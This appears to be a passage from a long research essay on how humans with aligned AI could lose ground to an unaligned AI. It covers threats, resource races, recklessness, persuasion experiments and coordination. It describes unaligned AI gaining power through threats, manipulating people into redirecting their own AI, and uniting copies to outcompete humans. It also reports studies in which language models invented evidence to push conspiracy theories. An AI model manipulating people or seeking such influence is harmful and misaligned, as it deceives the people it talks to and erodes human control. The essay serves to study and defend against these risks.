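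Suppose each side values the world in proportion to the part it controls. The X-agents keep 50% if they give in. If they refuse, they keep either 99% or nothing, so giving in is better for them if they think the Y-agents are more than about 49.5% likely to carry out the threat. The Y-agents risk only their own 1%, so if they bind themselves to the threat, they gain on average as long as the X-agents are more than 2% likely to give in. The X-agents could make the same threat to demand half of the Y-agents' 1%, but they would be risking 99% to gain half a percentage point, and would need to be about 99.5% sure of success.

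Once the X-agents have refused, the Y-agents would lose their 1% and gain nothing by destroying the world. Their threat is therefore believable only if they don't value their 1% or have committed themselves beforehand, perhaps by handing the decision to a machine programmed to carry out the threat. The X-agents can also commit themselves, by making it impossible for themselves to give in. If the Y-agents learn of this in time, they have no reason to make the threat. But if both sides commit before finding out what the other has done, the world is destroyed. Christiano had no strong view on how severe this problem was, though he could imagine it being a big deal.

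A majority could avoid all this by keeping the means of destruction away from the minority, but that might be very hard in the long run. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave the example of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Nobody knows whether it can be triggered. If it can, guarding 99% of the universe wouldn't be enough, because the minority could trigger it in the remaining 1%.

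### The button game

In April 2026, Dai posted a small game on LessWrong to show that strategy-stealing can fail even between players who judge actions purely by their consequences. In the game, one player gives in to the other without anyone destroying anything. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and several other readers argued with him about it.

Two players, A and B, compete for a prize. At most one of them can win, and both may lose.

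| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button. If A surrenders, B wins. If A presses the button, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same options with the roles reversed. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

The way to solve the game is to start at the end and work backwards.

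1. If both players pass, B expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
2. On B's turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, passing 1.5 and surrendering nothing. So B would press.
3. A can foresee this. If A passes, B presses and wins 60% of the time, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A.
4. If A presses first, A expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
5. If A surrenders, B wins for certain, which is worth 2 to A. So A surrenders.

B wins without pressing the button, even though A had the same button and the first turn. B wins because only A has something to lose. A would be fairly content with a world that B controls, while for B, losing to A is no better than ruin.

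Changing the players' preferences but not the rules confirms this. Here, a player is cautious if a rival's win is worth 2 to them, as it is to A, and selfish if it is worth nothing.

| First player | Second player | What happens | First player wins | Second player wins | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Selfish | First player surrenders | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Selfish | Cautious | First player presses | 60% | 0% | 40% |
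| Cautious | Cautious | Both pass | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Selfish | Selfish | First player presses | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Two cautious players each have an even chance of winning and run no risk of ruin. A cautious player facing a selfish one never wins, whoever moves first. A could press as a selfish player would and win 60% of the time, but by A's own values this is worse than surrendering.

Greenblatt expected negotiation to be fairly easy for the groups likely to compete over the long-run future. Dai answered that negotiation is easy in his game too, where the players reach an efficient outcome, one they couldn't both improve on, and nobody takes a risk. A still does badly, because only B can credibly threaten to risk ruin. Dai knew of no result showing that strategy-stealing approximately holds whenever bargaining is easy, and his game is a counterexample.

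How well the game fits AI depends on how much A values B's victory. If A valued B's victory at less than 1.8, A would press instead of surrendering. Someone who thinks a universe full of paperclips is as bad as an empty one values the paperclip AI's victory at zero, so they have no more to lose than the AI does. Dai's payoffs better fit a race between companies or countries that could each accept the other winning. But an AI that demands only half the universe, as the Y-agents did, leaves humans with a lot to lose, and their caution becomes a weakness again.

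### Recklessness

A player can also get ahead by taking risks that others won't. Christiano worried that agents who don't care whether the world survives could use productive but dangerous technologies. They could also make commitments that help them bargain but might sacrifice part of the universe. More cautious agents couldn't copy them without accepting the same dangers.

This matters even if an agent isn't completely indifferent to disaster. Suppose a new technology would give its user an extra 1% of the world's resources, but might destroy everything. An AI that already has 1% would double its holdings, so the gamble is worth taking if the chance of disaster is below 50%. For humans acting together with 99%, the same gain is worth it only if the chance is below 1%. Finnveden made the general point in his comment on Christiano's post that small groups have less reason to help prevent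 extinction, but benefit as much as anyone from large groups' caution.

Each of the 99 human groups is as small as the AI, so each might also find the gamble worthwhile. If they all took it to keep up with the AI, and each of the hundred players independently ran a 10% risk of destroying the world, the world would have about a 0.003% chance of surviving.

Christiano thought recklessness probably wasn't a big deal, because extinction seems much easier to cause on purpose than by accident. Fewer people are trying to cause it, but he didn't think the number was small enough to make accidents the greater danger. He added that this could change with the available technology.

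If Christiano is right that accidents are unlikely, a single reckless act gives little advantage, because a cautious agent can copy a strategy that has a 0.1% chance of disaster and lose only 0.1% of what it could otherwise expect. But if a hundred players each take that risk once, the chance of disaster is about 10%, and if each takes it ten times, it is 63%. Christiano's reason is therefore good if dangerous opportunities are rare or somebody limits how often people take them, but much weaker in a long competition where every new technology brings another gamble.

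His comparison also doesn't cover deliberate killing. Dai pointed out that some people want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and that they could build AI with this goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and thought the problem might deserve its own place on his list.

Carlsmith added a kind of recklessness that comes from not thinking. An agent that never considers whether its strategy will cause suffering can move faster than one that stops to check, even if the first agent would be appalled to learn the answer. Similarly, a company that overlooks a danger gets the same head start as one that doesn't mind it.

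### Racing for the stars

Greenblatt's main reply to the button game was that the long-run contest is close to fixed-sum if people have almost completely solved alignment. People who care about the long run mostly care about the resources of distant galaxies, and he thought the total amount of these resources was nearly fixed, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. Dai had doubted this since reading Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which suggested to him that settling space is more like a tragedy of the commons, where people ruin a shared resource because nobody can stop the others from using it.

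Hanson imagined a wave of settlement spreading from star to star, in which ships establish colonies that grow and launch more ships. If nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled systems, the colonists at the front of the wave will eventually be those who can sustain the highest average speed. Hanson could therefore predict, without knowing what these colonists valued, how long they would stay at each star and how many ships they would launch. *Against the Empire* (2008) describes the likely result as an expanding front of industry around a largely exhausted volume of space.

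Dai illustrated the waste with a simple contest. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy by burning some of what they have. If A burns a and B burns b, A wins a fraction a/(a + b) of the new galaxy and ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

A should keep burning until the last unit burned wins exactly one unit, which happens when b/(a + b)² = 1. B faces the same choice, so a = b = 0.25. Each player burns half of what it had, wins half of the new galaxy and ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the new galaxy evenly without a race, each would have ended up with one whole galaxy.

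So the total isn't fixed, but the two players still have equal shares, and the strategy-stealing assumption is about shares. The contest is more troubling with Christiano's proportions, if humans own 99% of the first galaxy and an unaligned AI owns 1%. The table applies Dai's formula to this case, with amounts in galaxies.

| How they compete for the second galaxy | Humans end with | AI ends with | Human share |
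|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees to a proportional split | 1.98 | 0.02 | 99% |
| Humans compete as a single player | 1.80 | 0.10 | 95% |
| 99 human groups compete separately | 1.00 | 0.01 | 99% |

A united humanity burns only 0.09 of a galaxy, because burning more would use up more than it won. The AI burns everything it has and takes a tenth of the new galaxy. The 99 separate groups keep their full share by holding the AI to 1%, but they burn 99% of what they own because each ignores the losses it causes the others. They end up with little more than half as much as they would have had by competing as one. In a race like this, the strategy that protects humanity's share can differ from the one that leaves it with the most resources.

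### How much the race would cost

Greenblatt doubted that such a race would burn many resources. As he understood it, a civilisation could send an absurd number of probes at close to the maximum speed using a very small fraction of its resources, so burning more wouldn't help. He wasn't very confident, and hadn't looked into it seriously because nothing seemed to depend on the answer.

Dai replied by quoting a language model's argument that the energy needed to accelerate a ship rises without limit as the ship approaches the speed of light, so racers would have to burn almost everything they had. Another participant objected that the passage had hardly any numbers, and that past a certain speed, going slightly faster can't give a meaningful lead.

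The numbers support the objection. The table gives the energy needed to bring a probe up to speed, as a multiple of the energy contained in the probe's mass. It also shows how much later than light the probe would arrive after travelling a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

| Speed, as a percentage of light speed | Energy needed | Arrives behind light by |
|---|---|---|
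| 90% | 1.3 | 111 million years |
| 99% | 6.1 | 10 million years |
| 99.9% | 21 | 1 million years |
| 99.99% | 70 | 100,000 years |

Each step takes three to five times as much energy as the one before, while the time left to save shrinks by a factor of about ten. The energy needed is also tiny compared with what a star contains. Launching a billion one-tonne probes at 99.99% of light speed would take the energy in 70 billion tonnes of matter, and the Sun has a mass of about 2 × 10²⁷ tonnes. Even if fuel for slowing down made each probe a million times heavier at launch, the whole fleet would need less than a ten-billionth of the Sun. *Relativistic Colonization* reports a similar argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy.

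Dai accepted that the argument about speed wasn't conclusive. He suggested that racers could gain an advantage by sending more ships instead of faster ones, including warships to escort them. He also questioned whether ships could cross the universe in one go. If they could compete only over distances of, say, ten times the gap between neighbouring galaxies, colonies along the way would keep finding new targets just ahead of them. If those colonies had a fast way of turning matter into energy, they would have reason to burn their stars quickly to reach the targets first.

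Distance also matters for Hanson's argument. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that his colonists make short hops, so selection has many generations to work on. Probes that fly directly to distant galaxies go through only a few generations, so selection has much less time to favor those that burn the most resources.

Greenblatt is probably right about speed, then. Numbers and weapons are harder to judge, because every side could build probes with few resources and it isn't clear when sending more would stop helping. Much depends on whether the first to arrive can hold a galaxy. *Against the Empire* predicts that settling a place would take vastly more resources if somebody already lived there, which would discourage latecomers.

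Another of Dai's reasons for doubting that the total is fixed was that matter may be worth more in large quantities. The amount of entropy (roughly, waste heat) that a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass, so two civilisations that merged their black holes could dispose of twice as much entropy as they could separately. This would favour large owners over small ones, so 99 human groups would benefit only if they pooled their matter.

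### Locust-like values

Carlsmith thought people often confuse two ways for competition to go wrong. In one, such as an ordinary arms race or a race to settle space, everyone would prefer to slow down. They need an agreement they can trust, which may be hard to reach, but nobody wants it to fail. He was optimistic that better technology for making commitments would prevent many of these races.

He was more worried about values that he called "locust-like", which favour growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't want to burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, because it could have made the galaxy into paperclips. Locusts would burn it gladly. An agreement to stop the burning offers them nothing, since burning is what they want. (They might still accept a border, if they cared more about how much they consumed than about how fast.)

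Suppose that in Dai's contest, locusts own half of the first galaxy and burn all of their half to compete for a new one. The other side's best reply is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it only 29% of the new galaxy. If the contest repeats for one new galaxy after another and the other side always plans only one galaxy ahead, the locusts take 84% of the second new galaxy and 98% of the fifth. By then the other side has about 0.62 of a galaxy and burns almost nothing to compete.

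It could have copied the locusts instead, burning everything each time and winning half of every new galaxy. After five contests it would still have a 50% share, but only of the one galaxy left, which is less than it owned after letting the locusts get ahead. This result assumes that burning more always wins more. If Greenblatt is right that probes need few resources, burning more gains the locusts very little in a race.

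Carlsmith admitted that he had cheated a bit in the example by searching all possible values for the ones hardest to compete with. Real competitors may be nothing like that, and Greenblatt thought strongly locust-like values weren't very likely. But competition might produce such values gradually. An agent that first wanted power as a means but comes to enjoy it for its own sake may gain a slight advantage over one that doesn't. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that the first locusts would therefore be only half-locusts. Carlsmith thought his argument applied to them too, to a lesser degree.

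He was also unsure how bad a universe of locusts would be. They would need spaceships and, if they had rivals, great intelligence. Consciousness might come with that intelligence, though nobody understands consciousness well enough to say. He thought people shouldn't simply let unconstrained competition happen, because it could plausibly end very badly.

### Defence in space and the price of control

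Locusts would be less dangerous if settled galaxies were easy to defend. The commenter who raised vacuum decay thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that galaxies are easy to defend, and estimated that leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith said people often tell him they are confident that defence beats offence in space, which seemed to surprise him. He expected that if they were wrong, there would be an arms race that no treaty could stop, because locusts would enjoy building weapons.

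The 80% is one person's guess about hypothetical wars fought with technology that doesn't exist yet. The 20% also seems to rest on the assumption that little is lost if defence wins. But a strong defence protects only places that are already settled, and locusts could still reach the others first. The commenter similarly argued that a rush to launch probes would favour people who don't stop to reflect, and would make it harder to put safeguards in place everywhere.

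The obvious safeguard is to prevent locusts from arising or growing strong. Carlsmith wrote that this might involve banning the creation of agents with such values and enforcing limits on settling space, reproduction, technical progress and military power. He found the list frightening, and compared it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. An authority strong enough to enforce those limits could become a tyranny, or stop learning and experiment. Its supporters tend to picture an ideal version, and may get a different one. Carlsmith still concluded that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition from locust-like values.

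It is unclear whether anyone could exercise that control, which would take great foresight and would have to prevent conflicts within the authority as well as outside it. Hanson (2008) argued that the behaviour of future settlers will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period, and there are reasons to think this period comes early. In a March 1998 email to Dai, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch settlers who slip out ahead of the wave of settlement rise roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai had suggested that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. Any limits would therefore need to be in force before the first ships left, or travel with them.

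When an audience member asked about alien civilisations, Carlsmith agreed that humans who had restrained their own competition would probably lose to fully grown alien locusts, or get caught in an arms race with them. He guessed that life is so rare that nobody else is within reach.

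## Persuasion, manipulation and changing values

An unaligned AI that can change what people want may not need to destroy what they own, or threaten to. Suppose an aligned AI manages a woman's fortune and follows her wishes. A thief might find it easier to persuade her to give the money away than to break into the AI. If she agreed, the AI would hand the money over while working as its designers intended.

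An unaligned AI could manipulate people into redirecting their own AI. Christiano called this "persuasion as fragility" and listed it next to people's physical vulnerability. The 99 human groups' AI could learn to manipulate people just as well, but the groups can't respond in kind because an unaligned AI has no owner to manipulate. An AI that acted on what its owner would want on reflection would be harder to redirect, though it would have to tell an honest change of mind from a manipulated one.

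### Values that are easier to argue for

Asymmetric persuasion happens when some values are easier to argue people into than others. Christiano listed it separately, and it can happen without unaligned AI or dishonesty.

A group with simple values may have an advantage in persuasion, even if every group has aligned AI and argues honestly. For example, one group might want only as much pleasure as possible, while another cares about pleasure, friendship, knowledge and privacy, in proportions that nobody has managed to write down. The first group can explain its creed in a sentence, so it may win more converts per conversation. The second could copy every technique the first one uses and still win fewer, because its values are harder to explain. If it simplifies its message, its converts will adopt the simplified values instead of the group's own.

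A small advantage of this kind compounds. Suppose a fraction x of people hold the simple values and everyone else holds the subtle ones. Each holder of the simple values converts a people a year when nearly everyone else disagrees, and each holder of the subtle values converts b in the same situation. If people mix freely, x grows at the rate

(a − b) × x × (1 − x).

The simple values then take ln(99)/(a − b) years to grow from 1% to half of the population. The same formula applies to an AI whose resources grow slightly faster than everyone else's. If the side with simple values wins a convert every eight years and the other side every ten, this takes about 180 years.

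Humans would still hold 99% of the world's resources, but most of those resources would serve values that hardly anyone held at the start. Whether that is a loss depends on why the simple values spread. People who adopted them for good reasons may be glad they did. But if the simple values spread only because they are easy to put in a slogan, subtler values lose for a reason unrelated to their merits.

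In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia argue that people with different background assumptions can rationally disagree more after seeing the same evidence. In that case, they have to agree on those assumptions before one can persuade the other. Data from 3,051 debates on an online forum fit this pattern. A value that rests on unfamiliar assumptions would therefore tend to spread slowly, however strong the case for it.

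In *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, Finnveden adds that values that are easy to argue for give an advantage in gathering influence only while humans are an important part of the strategic environment. If machines controlled everything and ignored people's opinions, changing those opinions would bring little advantage.

### Good reasons and manipulation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami et al., 2026) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion in general. Persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, whereas manipulation exploits weaknesses in their judgement, often while hiding the manipulator's aims. A rough test is whether the person keeps their new view after learning how they came to hold it.

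In the experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

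One participant gave an initial belief rating of 49 to the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The rating rose to 99 after the model invented evidence for the theory, then fell to 10 after a second conversation corrected the false claims. This is a clear case of manipulation, since the participant's belief fell sharply as soon as they found out where it had come from.

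The best example of persuasion by good reasons is a later experiment in which Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. When it argued against the conspiracy theories, belief in them fell by 11 points, about as much as without that instruction. A participant who learned how the model had persuaded them would have little reason to object.

In the borderline case, from the same experiment, the model argued for the theories under the truth instruction and still raised belief by 4.6 points, although only 5.9% of its claims were clearly false. Nearly all the theories were false, so it was mostly using true statements to support false conclusions. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that revealing part of the truth is often more persuasive than revealing all of it or none.

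Whether that counts as manipulation depends on what the listener expects. A lawyer may leave out facts that help the other side, because everyone in court knows there is another lawyer. A personal adviser who did the same would betray the person relying on them. The size of a change in belief can't show whether someone was manipulated, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures a model's use of manipulative methods separately from their effect on people.

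### How persuasive AI is

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a model persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. The researchers measured participants' agreement with the position on a 100-point scale and compared it with the agreement of people who had no such conversation.

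The models moved opinion by 8.3 points when simply told to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when told to supply facts and evidence. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently.

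Persuasive skill also took few resources to add. The researchers trained a model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would most change the listener's mind, and sent that one. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, as good as the older version of GPT-4o.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Of 466,769 claims that the researchers checked, 81% were accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts and 78% when it wasn't. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the errors may be a side effect of making so many claims rather than a cause of the persuasion, because one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up.

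A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The table shows the results for political opinions, in points on a 100-point scale. The figures come from more than one statistical analysis, so the columns don't always add up to the same total.

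| Human persuaders | Opinion change they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

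The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The AI answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and answer length, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters.

The AI was also better than human canvassers at persuading people to donate. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

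These experiments tested opinions on policy and small donations, and persuading a woman to give up her fortune is presumably much harder. They also didn't compare simple values with subtle ones. But if persuasion depends on the number of checkable claims, causes whose benefits can be counted may be easier to argue for. An advocate of saving lives can cite hundreds of figures, while someone defending privacy or wilderness for its own sake has fewer.

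### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their 2026 participants after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on what they gave.

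That is fairly reassuring about single conversations, but people talk to chatbots often, and repetition might sustain the effects or add to them. The *Talk2AI* dataset (2026) could help test this, since its participants discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks. Predicting which effects will last is difficult because, as *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, studies rarely measure the psychological process behind a change of mind.

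A thief doesn't need a lasting effect, though. The owner only has to stay persuaded until she has signed something she can't undo.

### Whether defence can keep up

*Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI* (2023) proposes a repeating cycle of using AI to find manipulative techniques before a hostile system does. It connects this idea to strategy-stealing because the aim is to block a route to power that humans and aligned AI couldn't use themselves.

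1. One AI tries to persuade people of both true and false statements.
2. Another studies the conversations and describes the tricks in terms people can understand.
3. A detector learns to recognise those tricks and warn people about them.
4. The first AI looks for new tricks that get past the detector.

Developers would release only the detector. People could check samples of its warnings, because it would flag things they understand. The proposal also favours methods of argument that work much better for truths than for falsehoods.

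A commenter objected that the researchers would end up with a manual for manipulating people, and compared the project to making viruses more dangerous to study them. The worry has some support. The 2026 persuasion study released only 24 of its transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. But an attacker may not need a manual, since Sabour, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found that an AI given only a hidden aim could sway people as effectively as one that used established psychological tactics.

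Later experiments have tested parts of the proposal. Smith and colleagues had 488 people ask for advice from an AI that was secretly pushing a harmful belief. People's belief moved 15.3 points toward it without warnings, but only 3.3 points with warnings that named each trick and the aim behind it. However, the warnings came from the manipulative AI's own plan, which a real attacker wouldn't share. When the researchers tried to identify the tricks from the text alone, two people agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them.

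In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) used a manipulation detector that worked from the text. Among their 150 participants, warnings during the conversation cut the rate at which people followed manipulative recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Briefing people beforehand made no significant difference. Most participants never reported noticing any manipulation, even though the warnings changed what some of them did. The result needs repeating because each group had only about 30 people. Even with the warnings, people still followed more than half of the manipulative recommendations, so the warnings didn't make them safe.

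Correcting false beliefs afterwards seems to work better. In the first conspiracy experiment, the model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory, and the correction then lowered it by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. However, participants received the correction immediately and learned from it that the AI had misled them. A real manipulator would be unlikely to arrange such a correction.

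Already knowing the truth also helps people resist falsehoods. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their own view, but falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. Truth had a smaller advantage when an AI argued than when a person did, so that advantage may shrink as AI gets more persuasive.

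Some defences don't require anyone to recognise manipulation. A wealthy person's AI adviser could pass on messages from strangers slowly and in short pieces. This would remove most of a persuader's AI's advantage over expert humans, though she would still face something as persuasive as a champion debater. She could also instruct her adviser in advance to wait several months before giving away more than a tenth of her wealth. Since much of the effect of a single conversation fades, she might well have changed her mind back by then.

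As another check, the owner could require two trusted friends who took no part in the conversation to approve any large gift. If each of the three people had an independent 20% chance of being fooled, the chance of fooling all of them would be 0.8%. The real chance would be higher, because an argument that fools one person is likely to work on that person's friends. Independent testers could also plant manipulative messages to see which ones the advisers catch. This testing matters because advisers are tempting targets. If most of the 99 groups used the same adviser, whoever corrupted it could influence all of those groups.

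The most extreme defence is isolation. Christiano suggested that people could stop talking to others except in tightly controlled settings, but doubted that they would accept this. He thought they might be fairly happy to keep physically away from danger, but would find losing contact with other people much harder to bear. Finnveden similarly included staying in touch with the world "without going insane" among the things people want besides influence. Isolation also keeps out corrections, so a person who went into it with a false belief might never lose that belief.

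Defence therefore looks most promising for large, rare decisions, where people have time to wait and get second opinions. It is harder to see what would protect someone from years of friendly conversation that gradually changed what they cared about. No single message would need to contain a trick, and the person might never make a decision that triggered a check.

### Value drift over generations

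Values also change without anyone trying to change them, and Christiano thought this was the most obvious way strategy-stealing had failed in the past. He gave the example of a sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the distant future, who would have had no good way to make his descendants carry them out. But if the nobleman was content to let wiser generations decide for themselves, he only had to help civilisation avoid doing anything rash.

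But he was much less worried about it than about other kinds of drift. His own values exist because many earlier generations gave way to later ones, so he was inclined to do the same for the next. He also thought that if he was right to consider himself wiser than his ancestors, his descendants might be wiser still. A smaller reason was that machines might make most decisions within about 60 years, which would make handing over to a new generation optional.

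Christiano acknowledged that technology could weaken these reasons. If parents could genetically engineer their children, or if technology and culture interacted in new ways, people might come to want things that seem alien today, and he was less sure he would welcome that. Persuasive AI makes the problem more pressing. It is reasonable to trust descendants who reach different conclusions by thinking and arguing as people always have, but less so if they learned what to want from a company's chatbot.

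To prevent such changes, a group would have to check each new generation of AI and protect its children from manipulation, and might have to reject useful technologies that could change what its members wanted. Carlsmith pointed out that an agent that doesn't care what its successors value can skip these precautions. If they slowed a group's growth by a tenth, the loss would compound like an alignment tax of the same size.

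The paperclip AI would have to guard against any drift in its successors' goals, since it needs them to keep pursuing paperclips, though copying a goal exactly may be easier for software than for people. People who share Christiano's attitude to their descendants would have less to guard against, because they can accept ordinary drift and need to prevent only drift toward alien values. Agents that would accept any successor wouldn't need to guard against drift. Their descendants may gain influence, but nothing ensures that those descendants will keep their ancestors' values.

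## Coordination between many humans and a unified AI

People whose values never changed would still have to cooperate with others who want different things. If everyone in the world owned the same amount, each of Christiano's 99 groups would contain about 80 million people. An unaligned AI with the same resources could consist of many copies of one program, all with the same goal. The copies could put all their resources into the most promising project without caring which copy holds the money. People have to agree on who pays, who decides and who gets the proceeds, and then check that their partners keep their word.

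Explicit goals also make coordination easier. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples could settle their conflict by building a factory that makes six paperclips for every four staples. People who don't yet know what they want can't write down a compromise like that. They need a way to decide together later, and whoever controls it could abuse it. Christiano, who credited Dai with the point, worried that unaligned AIs with 1% of the world's resources might form a very efficient coalition while humans failed to form 99 coalitions to match it.

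### Economies of scale

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai argued that coordination costs limit how large companies grow. Bigger companies can often operate more cheaply, for example by spreading fixed costs over more sales, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Employees look after their own careers and hide bad news, and managers spend money watching them. If all the workers were AGIs (artificial general intelligences, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) aligned with the chief executive, most of these costs would disappear and the company could grow much larger.

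It could also absorb companies in other industries. Suppose one monopoly makes a chip for $20 and another puts one in each robot it sells. The robot has no other costs, nobody will pay $100 for it, and every dollar off the price brings one more buyer. The chip maker does best by charging $60. The robot maker then charges $80 and sells 20 robots, and the two companies make a combined profit of $1,200. A single owner of both would charge $60 for the robot, sell 40 and make $1,600. The separate companies could in theory negotiate the same result, but each has reason to lie about its costs.

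When human companies merge, they have to manage a larger staff with conflicting interests. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AIs, since two of them could create a third AI to act for both. He later wrote that, considering efficiency alone, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything.

None of this requires the AI to be unaligned. Dai thought some countries might put their whole economies under an AI loyal to one leader or a small group, and outcompete countries that refused. A dictator could therefore steal an unaligned AI's strategy more easily than a democracy could. In that case, humans might keep their 99%, but very few people would control it.

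Shah found the argument compelling for human-level AI that serves one person, but he had several objections. In his experience of large companies, the problem was that the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand, not that he wanted something different from his employer. Loyal AIs would have to communicate such a plan too. Dai answered that the company could run its divisions almost as separate businesses, with a chief executive who stepped in only where cooperation would help. Shah came to agree that conflicting interests matter more than the other difficulties. Dai stayed somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly.

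Shah expected the laws that limit corporate power to survive, so he worried mainly about governments that their citizens no longer control. He doubted that economic competition would force countries to centralise, since an inefficient country doesn't disappear. Dai thought such a country would still lose bargaining power and eventually have little say in the long-run future. He admitted that many Western intellectuals had once expected, on theoretical grounds, that Soviet planning would beat markets, which is a reason to doubt his own prediction.

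### How much unity is worth

If the AI gets e times as much influence from each unit of resources as humans do, its 1% counts as e and the humans' 99% still counts as 99. Its share is then

e/(e + 99).

This is about 9% if e is 10, and one half if e is 99.

To see where a number like 10 might come from, suppose larger groups are more efficient, so that output per unit of resources grows with the size of the group raised to a power k. Then

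e = (AI's size ÷ size of a typical human group)^k.

If k is 0.1, doubling a group's size raises its output per unit by 7%. If k is 0.5, it raises it by 41%.

| Size of each human group compared with the AI | AI's share if k = 0.1 | AI's share if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| One tenth | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| One hundredth | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| One ten-thousandth | 2.5% | 50.3% |

Humans don't have to unite completely to avoid the loss. They need groups as large as the AI, and one hundredth of the world economy is roughly the economy of the Netherlands. If they did all unite, economies of scale would work in their favour, and with k at 0.5 the AI would end up with only 0.1%. (No real industry gets more efficient at the same rate forever, so the bottom row is an extreme case.)

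Coordination matters as well as size, because the 18 million people in the Netherlands have their own plans. A human group that lost half its output to monitoring and office politics would be half as efficient as an equally large AI, which makes e equal to 2 and gives the AI just under 2%. For e to reach 99 through waste alone, humans would have to lose about 99% of their output. A one-time loss from poor coordination therefore looks survivable. Poor coordination becomes dangerous if it slows growth every year, because the loss then compounds like a recurring alignment tax.

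### Christiano's remedies

Christiano didn't expect this to be a big problem, because he thought that people who want flexible influence have reasonably good ways of cooperating. To test his suggestions on a simple case, suppose a hundred people own one unit of resources each, and the resources would be ten times as productive if they were all in one project. Each person produces 1 alone, so the group produces 100 in total if they work separately and 1,000 if they work together.

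The hundred people could hold a lottery for control of everything. Each entrant would have a 1% chance of controlling all 1,000 units of resources, which is worth 10 units on average. The winner would have no partners to argue with, so could act as single-mindedly as any AI. But the entrants have to trust that the draw is fair, that the losers will hand over their resources, and that the winner won't do something terrible. Suppose one of the hundred is a sadist, and an entrant gets nothing from anybody else's win. The lottery is then better for her than working alone only if the sadist's victory would harm her less than her own victory would benefit her.

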